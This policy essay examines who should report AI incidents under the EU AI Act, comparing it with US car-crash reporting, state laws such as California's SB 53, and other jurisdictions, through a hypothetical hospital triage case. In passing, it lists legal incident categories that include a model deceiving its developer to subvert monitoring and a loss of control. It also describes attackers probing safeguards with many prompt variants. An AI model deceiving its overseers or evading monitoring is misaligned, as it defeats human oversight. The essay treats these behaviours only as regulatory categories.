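Better figures exist for the cost of reporting in the car industry. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies, under its Standing General Order, to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver-assistance systems. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions, while advanced driver-assistance systems steer and control the speed but need an attentive driver.

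NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which the agency wrote to justify the paperwork to the White House budget office, estimates that each report takes two hours. An engineer spends one hour on it, and an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computing manager spend 20 minutes each. At their pay rates, each report costs $252.59. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year, at a total cost of roughly $2.4 million.

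NHTSA expects to spend another $708,000 or so reading the reports, about 29 cents for every dollar that companies spend writing them. It assumes that three quarters of the reports take 15 minutes to review and that the rest take two hours on average.

These figures exclude the cost of investigating a crash and of monitoring vehicles. NHTSA expects companies that make or operate automated driving systems to monitor all their crashes anyway. A car-industry association and the Texas Department of Transportation, among others, questioned the estimates. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged that some reports were more complex but stood by its figures as industry averages.

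A report on an AI incident would probably cost more, because the Code of Practice calls for a root-cause analysis from model providers. Even if it cost ten times as much, a model provider would have to file about 80 reports a year to spend €200,000 on reporting, the cost of monitoring in the invented example (treating a dollar as a euro). If monitoring costs anything close to that, most of the saving from the cut-off comes from companies not having to monitor.

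That suggests another low-burden option, which is to require model providers to report the serious incidents they hear about without requiring them to search for incidents. The US order works much like this. A company's duty begins when it receives notice of a crash, including through a customer's complaint or a news story. The company must update its report if it learns new information about certain important details, but according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, it doesn't have to seek out more information.

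The drawback is that companies may not hear about every incident. Makers of driver-assistance systems that send little data back may never learn of a crash unless the car's owner contacts them. This kind of duty could even reward a company for not finding out about incidents.

### Several reports on one crash

The US order also offers evidence on double reporting, which would become more common if the EU extended the duty to more model providers. The order applies to vehicle manufacturers, equipment manufacturers and companies that operate automated vehicles. If one company developed the driving software and another operated the test cars, both would probably hear of a crash, and under earlier versions of the order both had to report it.

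NHTSA concluded that these duplicates "provided little investigative value". They sometimes caused confusion because it wasn't immediately clear that a second report was about a crash the agency already knew about. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, therefore requires only one company to report each crash, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA encourages a company that knowingly files a second report to cite the first, and gives reports on the same crash a shared identification number where it can match them.

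The estimated burden of the order fell 39%, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. But NHTSA doesn't say how much of this came from removing duplicates, and it made several other changes at the same time. It dropped a requirement to file monthly reports even when there was nothing to report, shortened the form, stopped asking for reports on some minor crashes, and replaced a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes with a five-day one. Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Part of the fall also reflects the companies' growing experience and NHTSA's better estimates.

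Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new order no longer required companies to report some crashes and did little about underreporting.

NHTSA's experience suggests that a second report on the same event is often a waste of time, which partly supports the EU's cut-off. But when NHTSA dropped the second report, it kept each company responsible for either reporting the crash or making sure that another company had done so. A company that knows something materially different must report that too. The EU's cut-off makes no such exception for a model provider that has information the system provider lacks.

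The exception for different information would matter a lot for AI, because two reports on the patient's death could easily contain different facts. Company S would know what happened at the hospital and how its own software had handled the patient's record. Company M might know that it had updated the model the day before, or that another customer had complained of the same error.

Wei and Heim give an example of useful overlapping reports from aviation. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, staff of the US air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database. Their reports also added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources. Wei and Heim argue that wider coverage matters most when different parties hold different information, and they expect this to be true of AI because its supply chain is complex.

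Wider coverage also has drawbacks. If the threshold for reporting is too low, regulators may receive more reports than they can use, and if reporting takes too much effort, people may stop doing it. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap, and this makes the data hard to combine. One remedy is a single point of contact, such as the US Coast Guard centre that receives reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each one to the agencies that need it. The European Commission proposed something similar for cybersecurity incidents in November 2025, under the motto "report once, share many". Such an arrangement could reduce the burden of double reporting on AI without exempting either the model provider or the system provider.

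NHTSA also used a different kind of threshold, reducing the number of reports mainly by leaving out less serious crashes, such as some that cause less than $1,000 of damage. Small companies still have to report deaths, but NHTSA expects a company with fewer vehicles to have fewer crashes and so a smaller burden. The EU's cut-off depends on the model instead of the event, so it exempts Company M from reporting a death as well as a trivial error.

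### Training compute as a measure of risk

The cut-off does not necessarily exempt the providers whose models are least likely to cause harm, which makes it harder to defend. It is based on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, commonly estimated as six per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6.3 × 10^24 operations and falls below the cut-off. With 25 trillion tokens, the same model would need 1.05 × 10^25 and exceed it. The second version might be somewhat more capable, but there is no obvious reason why an investigator would need its provider's help more.

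There is still a reasonable case for using training compute. Meyers and colleagues summarise the arguments of supporters such as Heim and Koessler (2024). Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. More capable models could do more damage if misused or if they pursue the wrong goals, and people are likely to use them more widely and rely on them more heavily. Training compute is also an objective number that developers know early and outsiders can check. Regulators can use it as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

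Like any simple measure, the threshold misclassifies some models. A false positive is a model above the threshold that poses no systemic risk, so its provider pays for duties that achieve little. A false negative is a model below it that does pose such a risk. Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but the provider of a model above it is meant to escape the duties only "exceptionally". Meyers and colleagues infer that lawmakers were more worried about false negatives. They add that politicians may now care more about false positives because of concern about Europe's competitiveness.

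Distillation, in which developers use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one, could produce false negatives. The smaller model may inherit some of the larger one's risks while needing far less compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a distilled model counts as part of the original if the original provider made it or had it made, but not if another company distilled it independently. Providers of similar models could therefore have different duties depending on who made the models.

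Developers can also improve a model without much more compute, for example by choosing better training data or combining several small models. Meyers and colleagues mention the V3 and R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which performed very well at relatively low cost, apparently with the help of other companies' models. Even supporters of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds would become less useful if the link between scale and performance weakened.

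Companies may also try to keep their models below the systemic-risk threshold. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem in US states that exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the key needed to read the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Redesigning an AI model would be harder than using a legal loophole, but a company whose planned model was slightly above the threshold of 10^25 operations would have a reason to train it a little less.

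Even a perfect measure of systemic risk would be a poor way to decide who should help after an incident. Company M's model could contribute to the deaths of individual patients in several hospitals even if the Act correctly classified it as posing no systemic risk.

The best argument for measuring compute, that regulators can do it early, is also weaker for incident reporting. Measuring early makes sense for duties that apply before release, when nobody knows how people will use a model. Incident reporting starts after release, when there is better evidence of how much harm a model could do, such as its number of users and past incidents. A provider needs some notice if it has to set up a monitoring system, but not if it only has to answer questions.

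Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as an alternative threshold. They argue that it reflects how many people are exposed to a risk, doesn't depend on a particular technology, and is easier to measure and harder to manipulate than compute. I doubt it would be easier to measure for models inside other companies' products. Company M can count the businesses that pay for its API but not the patients their products affect, and if it released the model for download, it might not know which businesses use it. A duty to answer questions after a serious incident wouldn't need a compute or user threshold, because its cost would depend mostly on how often investigators asked for help.

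## How laws outside the EU assign the reporting duty

California, New York and Illinois require AI incident reports only from companies that develop the most advanced models. Company S would not have to report the patient's death under any of these laws. Company M probably wouldn't either, because the laws cover far fewer kinds of incident than the AI Act. Elsewhere, many governments either impose no reporting duty or impose it on organisations that use AI, such as banks.

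### Three American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's cut-off. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

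Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's definition, which covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's parameters without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

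The patient's death doesn't seem to fit any of these. Nobody stole the model, it didn't deceive Company M, and misjudging a patient's symptoms is not a loss of control in the ordinary sense. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if the same error killed 60 patients in different hospitals, it would probably not count, because the law's categories of catastrophic risk concern weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and other crimes, and loss of control.

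SB 53 can also require a developer to judge how much its model contributed to a harm, compared with other software, before it knows whether it has to report. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The developer might not know how another company's software worked, and it would have an interest in blaming that software. The EU's AI Act also makes reporting depend on a causal link, but for Company S that link is between the harm and its system as a whole. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it is enough that the model's involvement led indirectly to the harm, so the model provider doesn't have to judge how large its model's contribution was before it reports.

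*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes a similar objection to the rule on deceptive models. A developer often needs more information to tell whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk, and the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report. The shorter deadline doesn't affect the triage case, because the patient's death still isn't a reportable incident.

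A Californian developer's incident report can be brief. According to LawAI, it must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The state may therefore learn of an incident without learning whether the model or the rest of the system caused it.

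California keeps the reporting burden low by covering few incidents and asking for little information about each. It may not need to do both. Arnold and Llerena argue that lawmakers can require reports on a wider range of harms when the reports are this simple. In the US car industry, NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes only two hours, which supports their argument.

### Covering all of a developer's models

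California may soon widen its law. In September, the governor issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). LawAI explains that the order directs a state agency to recommend amendments, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. In December, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that the governor was planning another order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster.

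One recommendation from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is to attach the duty to the developer instead of the model. A frontier developer now has to report only incidents involving models above 10^26 operations. Under the proposal, it would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its foundation models (the law's term for broadly capable models), including those still in training.

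LawAI's reason is that developers are learning to train capable models with less compute. It expects models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to soon surpass today's most capable models, and the reporting duty would then miss some of the models that matter most. It is not publicly known whether the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face was above that threshold.

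Anthropic's figures suggest that this is already happening. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26.

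If they do, Anthropic is a frontier developer but has to report only incidents involving its largest models. The amendment would extend the duty to all its other models. The case for a similar change in the EU is weaker for now, because a model slightly below 10^26 operations is still well above the EU's cut-off of 10^25. But if training keeps becoming more efficient, the EU will eventually have the same problem.

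Under LawAI's proposal, a company would still have to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to count as a frontier developer. This is a problem if compute is becoming a poor way to identify capable models, because it will then also become a poor way to identify the companies that make them. For example, if two companies built equally capable models with 5 × 10^25 operations each, and only one of them had also trained a model above the threshold, only that company would have to report incidents involving its smaller model.

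This may not matter much yet, because companies that make the best small models often make large ones too. If that changes, California's Department of Technology can advise legislators under SB 53 on redefining which companies the law covers, though legislators would still have to act on the advice, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

LawAI would also make developers report some incidents that cause no harm, such as the theft of an unreleased model's parameters or an autonomous cyberattack by a model. Developers would have to report near misses, preserve evidence for five years and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The detection requirement would stop a company from avoiding reports by not looking for problems, but it would also bring back some of the cost of monitoring.

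None of this would help much in the triage case, because a mistaken urgency rating falls outside the proposed definition. The definition includes individual deaths only if a model materially contributes to them within one of the catastrophic-risk categories or through automated AI research.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

A federal bill could replace the incident-reporting rules in all three states. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, with more requirements for larger developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader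 Great American AI Act.

As introduced, the bill would require any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The company would have to report theft of a model, a model's deception of its developer, and loss of control of a model even if nobody had been hurt. This would make the federal duty broader than California's current one, but Company S would still have no duty to report, and a single patient's death would still be unlikely to qualify.

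The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees over the summer had reached a full House vote. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. There has been little sign of progress since then.

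### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of other countries. It covers places that influence how people use AI but have no company that trains models above 10^26 operations. Besides the EU, the sample consists of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; and Australia.

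The sample contained 27 provisions that imposed or recommended some duty to report serious AI incidents as of 30 July 2026. Nine covered providers, and only three of those were binding and in force, all of them in EU law. Of the other six, two were in non-binding EU guidance, two were in a Brazilian bill that has not passed, and two were in non-binding British and Australian documents. No provision in the sample from outside the EU placed a binding duty on providers to report serious AI incidents.

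The study behind this finding excluded the United States and China, and its sample doesn't include Vietnam, which has its own AI law. It also covered only rules connected to general-purpose AI, so Company S might still have to report the death under a country's ordinary medical-device law. The EU's lead is smaller than it looks, because two of its three binding provisions probably apply to little until the delayed high-risk rules take effect.

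Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had only the duties that come from EU law.

### Duties on users, suppliers and intermediaries

South Korea comes closest to the EU in regulating models, but its reporting duty falls on financial companies instead of model providers. Schwab and colleagues explain that the country's 2025 Framework Act and its implementing decree impose binding obligations on providers of general-purpose AI and set a compute threshold, but neither creates a way to report serious incidents. Under guidelines for the financial sector, companies should immediately tell their supervisor about an AI incident that could escalate into a systemic risk, even if it has not happened yet.

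A Korean bank that used Company S's software to approve loans might therefore report a fault that neither Company S nor Company M had to report. But the guidelines are voluntary, carry no penalty for failing to report and don't cover hospitals. When the survey came out, the government was consulting on further rules for operators of AI above the compute threshold, and these rules may add a reporting duty for those operators.

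Other governments divide the duty further. India has separate provisions for an authority, a deployer, a supplier and an intermediary such as an online platform, but none for the company that built the model. Only the duty on intermediaries is binding. They must report material connected with certain offences, and can lose their legal protection if they fail to act. In Israel, the duties fall on deployers and regulated financial bodies. Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI covers public bodies and the companies that sell to them, so a system provider may have to report because it sells to a public body.

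Many of these rules use reporting channels that already existed for data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. This keeps costs down because companies already know the regulator and the procedure. But an AI incident may not resemble the events these channels were built for. The triage assistant could rate a patient wrongly without leaking data, going offline or triggering a suspicious payment.

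Every duty in the survey requires one company or public body to report on what it controls. As in the EU, no authority has the task of combining the reports to find failures that recur across models or products. A regulator could therefore receive reports of the same allergy error from several note-summarising assistants and still miss the connection.

### What the EU could borrow

The table compares the main designs and shows who would have to report the patient's death under each, leaving aside medical-device law and assuming the EU's high-risk rules apply in full.

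| Law or proposal | Who reports | What triggers a report | Where the cut-off lies | Who reports the patient's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | System providers and model providers | A serious incident, including one death | High-risk use for systems; usually 10^25 operations for models | Company S, and Company M if its model is above the cut-off |
| California's SB 53 | Model developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Models above 10^26 operations | Probably nobody |
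| LawAI's amendments to SB 53 | Model developers | A wider list, including some incidents without harm | All models of a developer that has trained one above 10^26 operations | Probably nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Model developers | Critical safety incidents, some without harm | Developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations | Probably nobody |
| South Korea's financial guidelines (voluntary) | Financial companies | An actual or possible AI incident that could become systemic | Financial sector only | Nobody |

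None of these designs would be a good replacement for the AI Act's, which at least requires someone to report the patient's death. Under the American laws, a government could learn about a stolen or uncontrollable model, but not about most of the harm that faulty AI products do to individuals. The Korean guidelines cover only one sector and can't force anyone to report.

Laws outside the EU offer little support for the EU's cut-off. Most of them exempt providers of smaller models, but for reasons that don't depend on system providers being better at attribution. The American laws do so because they are aimed at catastrophes, and the Asian rules mostly follow existing relationships between regulators and companies.

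The EU could still adopt LawAI's idea of attaching the duty to the developer, and it would work better there than in California because one death is enough to trigger a report in the EU. A company with one systemic-risk model would have to report serious incidents involving its smaller models too. It would already have staff and procedures for reporting to the AI Office, so the extra cost should be modest if it had to report only the incidents it heard about. Companies that make only smaller models would pay nothing. But if Company M had never trained a systemic-risk model, it would have no duty to report the patient's death, even if hundreds of hospitals relied on its model.

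## What model providers, system providers and deployers can each observe

The second claim for the cut-off is that companies further down the chain can better tell whether an incident relates to the model or to the system. In the triage case, the hospital, Company S and Company M each have part of that information. How much Company M can see depends on how it supplies the model and what data its contracts let it keep.

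### The evidence behind one low rating

To explain the low urgency level, an investigator would have to trace the case from what the nurse typed to the patient's death. The table shows who would normally have each piece of evidence if Company S uses Company M's API and both companies keep logs. Hidden instructions are those that Company S adds to every request. A tool call is the model's request for other software to do something, such as look up a blood test.

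| Evidence | Hospital | Company S | Company M |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the nurse typed | Yes, if the hospital saves it | Yes | Yes, as part of the request |
| Hidden instructions | No | Yes | Yes, as part of the request |
| Patient's record | The full record | The parts its software retrieved, and what it cut | Only the parts Company S sent |
| Tool calls | Only those that reached the hospital's own systems | Yes | The calls the model made and the results it got back |
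| Model version and settings | No | The version and settings it asked for | The same, plus any changes behind the version name |
| Model's answer | Only the urgency level on the screen | The raw answer and the urgency level | The raw answer |
| What staff did next | Yes | Only what they did inside the assistant | No |
| Harm to the patient | Yes | Only if the hospital reports it | Only if somebody reports it |

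Each request to Company M contains everything the model reads, but Company M can't see what was left out. If Company S's software cut off a line about chest pain, Company M would see a short record and a reasonable answer to it. Company S could find the omission by comparing the request with the full record, which supports the second claim. The support is weaker if the request was complete and the answer was wrong, because Company S could see that the model had made a mistake but not whether Company M had changed something the night before.

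Both companies need logs to do any of this. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 12 of the AI Act will require systems like the triage assistant to record events automatically. Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't state who can access these records or when one company must pass them to another. Tool calls can also leave evidence with outside services, and OpenAI warns its customers that data sent to those services falls under the services' own retention policies.

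### How the supply route changes the evidence

If Company M sold its own triage assistant, it would have nearly everything in the table except the full patient record, what staff did next and the harm. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives ChatGPT as an example of this arrangement.

When another company uses the model through an API, the provider's terms determine how long it keeps the exchange. To detect abuse, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect someone from harm. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic doesn't keep conversations by default, except those with its "Covered Models", which it keeps for 30 days. But the same document calls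 30-day retention the "standard" setting for a customer's workspace, so Company S may want to check its contract.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models concerned, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and explains that the company chooses them for their capabilities. The effect is similar to the AI Act's cut-off, because Anthropic monitors its strongest models most closely. If Company S chose a smaller and cheaper model for triage, Anthropic might have no record of the exchange.

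Even a 30-day retention period may be too short. Suppose the nurse uses the assistant on 1 March, the patient dies on 3 March, and a hospital review connects the death to the low rating on 10 April. Company S can probably still report on time if it first hears of the death that day, but Company M will normally have deleted its copy of the exchange by 31 March.

Many hospitals would prefer Company M not to keep patient data. Under zero data retention, which is available to approved customers, the provider processes a request and then discards the content. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for meeting any legal requirements on moderation and reporting. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks, and it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Such checks would be unlikely to flag a polite medical question with a mistaken answer.

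European customers have another reason to choose such an arrangement. OpenAI will store their data in Europe only if they first adopt one of several controls that limit what the company keeps or what its staff can read. A hospital's request for local storage can therefore reduce the evidence available to the model provider.

### Cloud companies in the middle

Company S might instead get the model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many providers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies each provider's software into accounts that the provider can't access, so the provider can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs.

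Claude Fable 5 was an exception in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted the model on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days. According to AWS's *Data retention*, that setting is now legacy. Anthropic still requires 30-day retention for Covered Models on Bedrock, but the data stays with AWS. If a model provider requires human review, AWS staff do it, and AWS doesn't share the content with the provider.

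Company S can't tell from the cloud company's name alone where its evidence is. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude models that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, and the managing company handles the customer's data. Amazon customers can similarly choose between Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service where Anthropic handles the data.

There may also be no copy of the exchange. AWS leaves Bedrock's detailed request logging off unless the customer turns it on. If Company S chose zero retention, left this logging off and kept no logs in its own software, the hospital might have only the urgency level that appeared on the nurse's screen.

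Meyers and colleagues observe that the AI Act barely provides for these cloud platforms. Its rules on distributors mainly concern systems, whereas the platforms generally supply models. The duty in Article 25 to agree on information and assistance doesn't clearly apply to platform operators either. Yet a platform operator may be the only company that can see many customers using the same model. Meyers and colleagues suggest that operators could help spread news of serious incidents, vulnerabilities and model updates.

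### Downloaded and fine-tuned models

If Company S downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, Company M sees nothing unless somebody tells it. Stein and colleagues warn that usage data would be hard to collect at scale if many small organisations ran models on their own hardware. But Company S has the model file, so nobody else can change the model without its knowledge, and it can run the patient's case again months later.

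Fine-tuning means training a model further on extra examples. Company M knows how it trained the original model, and Company S knows which old triage records it added during fine-tuning. If Company S fine-tunes through OpenAI's API, OpenAI keeps the uploaded files and training job records until the customer deletes them or a file reaches an expiry date the customer has set. Evidence about fine-tuning may therefore last longer than evidence about the conversation that preceded the patient's death. If Company S fine-tunes a downloaded model, only Company S has a record of what it added.

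### What only the model provider can see

Company M's most useful evidence may come from its other customers. Suppose 50 companies use its model to summarise medical notes, and each normally finds one missing allergy a month. After an update, each finds two. A single company has little reason to worry, because if such errors occur at random and average one a month, it will find two or more in about 26% of months.

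Across all 50 companies, however, the total rises from 50 to 100. Chance alone would typically move the total by about seven in either direction (the square root of 50), so the rise is almost certainly real. Company M is best placed to notice it, but only if its customers report their errors, because it can see the summaries its model writes but not the allergies that doctors later find missing from them.

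Company M also knows when it has updated the model. OpenAI gives some versions dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, which helps customers track changes. But a model's answers also depend on the hardware and software that run it, which customers usually can't see.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Faulty chips could turn a model's answers into gibberish. In another incident, the software that ran the models was incompatible with the software for fine-tuning them, and Microsoft fixed the problem by returning customers in certain regions to an earlier version. A customer would have seen only errors or strange answers from a model with the same name as before. In these cases Microsoft, as the cloud host, had evidence that the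 company that trained the model might not have had.

Training history is harder for anyone but the model provider to reconstruct. If the model underrates heart attacks with unusual symptoms, Company M can check whether its training data contained few such cases. Company S can show that the weakness exists but has to guess at the cause.

### What only the system provider and the hospital can see

Company M can see that somebody asked its model a medical question, but it may not know whether the question concerned a real patient, a training exercise or one of Company S's own tests. Company S knows what it built the assistant to do. Stein and colleagues similarly divide the data that governments could request. They expect the companies that host models to supply the number of users and the volume of use, and application developers to supply information about what people use AI for.

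The hospital knows the circumstances in which the rating was used. The nurse may have doubted the low rating and asked a doctor to look at the patient, or the ward may have been too busy for anyone to question it. Most importantly, the hospital learns what happened to the patient, and nobody can tell that the rating was wrong without that information.

Even the hospital doesn't see every outcome, since a patient sent home with a low rating might die elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues argue that providers and deployers may both be unable to detect some harms, especially diffuse ones, and that these harms come to light only when the people affected report them.

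The second claim has a broad version, about access to information in general, and a narrower version, about attribution. The facts known to the hospital and Company S support the broad version more.

In a 2024 position paper, Stein and colleagues proposed that governments help link these kinds of information, for example by matching incident reports with records of how people had used a system. They didn't test the idea on AI, but supported it with examples from other fields, such as the US drug regulator, which combines population-wide data with individual doctors' observations.

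### How incidents come to light

In the Microsoft study, Chen and colleagues also examined who notices incidents first. They searched the company's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024 and found hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI. People reported 38.3% of them, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the other services.

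The 38.3% includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers as well as from customers, so it doesn't measure how many incidents only a customer could have noticed. The newness of the services may also explain some of the difference. About 46% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The data end in early 2024, so today's monitors may do better.

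To study symptoms and causes, the researchers read a smaller set of severe incidents. About half involved slow or failing services, and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or faulty content filters, and users often discovered these problems. This is unsurprising, because a monitor can easily detect a failed request, but a wrong answer can arrive on time and without an error message. The patient's low urgency rating, for example, would have looked like a successful request.

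The findings on causes are less favourable to the second claim. The researchers attributed only 14.1% of the severe incidents to customers using the service incorrectly, and the rest to infrastructure, configuration, code and operating errors, most of which a customer could not have inspected. But the sample comes from the host's own records, which would leave out failures that customers blamed on their own software and never reported. It also covers a single company and consists mostly of technical failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often the host would hold the decisive evidence after a patient's death.

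### Monitoring without reading customers' data

One objection to more monitoring by model providers is that it means surveilling their customers. If Company M monitored the triage assistant, it would collect nurses' questions and parts of patients' records. It might also learn about a competitor's product, since, as Meyers and colleagues note, companies in the AI supply chain can be both customers and competitors of each other.

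Customers have already made a version of this objection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the company's strongest models when it introduced 30-day data retention for them in June 2026. To use the models, they would have had to tell their own customers that another company was storing data, and update their contracts. Some also work under rules that limit who may read certain material, such as drug-safety reports.

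Anthropic kept the data because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A check that examines each exchange separately and then discards it could miss the pattern. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers work this way.

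Both companies have since designed ways to look for patterns without staff reading the content. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, automated systems compare related exchanges while the content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert. OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August 2026.

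Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts and sends alerts directly to them. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic lets some customers use its strongest generally available models with zero data retention for internal applications. Company S would need separate terms because it sells its assistant to hospitals.

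These tools address much of the surveillance objection, but they detect misuse rather than honest mistakes. Anthropic describes searching for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. A nurse's ordinary question and a mistaken answer would match neither. Even if an alert reached Company M, its category and severity wouldn't explain why the model had failed, so Company S would still have to share the exchange.

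Company M could look for mistakes by collecting error counts instead of conversations. In the allergy example, each of the 50 companies could send Company M a monthly count of the errors it found and the version of the model it was using. Company M would see the total double after the update without reading any patient's notes.

A failure that affected only one product might still not be noticeable in a total. If one company's errors rose from one to ten while the other 49 companies still had one each, the total would rise from 50 to 59, which could easily be chance. That company would see the problem immediately. Company M could also find it by examining each customer's figures separately, but smaller groups offer less privacy. If a hospital had only one death that month, even a count might identify the patient.

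## Testing whether the model or the system caused an incident

Records can show what happened before the patient died, but not what would have happened if one part of the product had been different. To find that out, investigators have to change that part, run the case again and compare the results. They also need to agree on what "caused by the model" means, because reasonable definitions can lead to opposite conclusions.

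### Three meanings of "caused by the model"

"The model caused the incident" can mean that the harm would not have happened with another model. The answer then depends on which model investigators compare it with. A reasonable choice would be one that Company S could have bought at the time for a similar price. If investigators compared Company M's model with the best model in the world, they could blame Company M for almost any mistake.

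The phrase can also mean that the model did not behave as documented. Suppose Company M documented that the model follows instructions to point out missing information. If the model ignored such an instruction, it was faulty by Company M's own standard.

Investigators can also ask whether Company S used the model outside its stated limits. If it did, they would normally blame the system, even if the model's answer was poor.

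The table applies these tests to three versions of the patient's death.

| What investigators find | Would another model have avoided the low rating? | Did the model break its documented behaviour? | Did Company S exceed the stated limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misjudged unusual heart-attack symptoms. Company M had promised nothing about such cases and had told customers to have a clinician check every answer, but the assistant showed ratings without a check. | Yes | No | Yes |
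| Company S's software cut a line about chest pain. Every model that investigators try gives the shortened record a low rating. | No | No | No |
| The record lacked a blood-pressure reading. Company M had documented that its model would point out such gaps when told to, but it didn't, and neither did the comparison model. | No | Yes | No |

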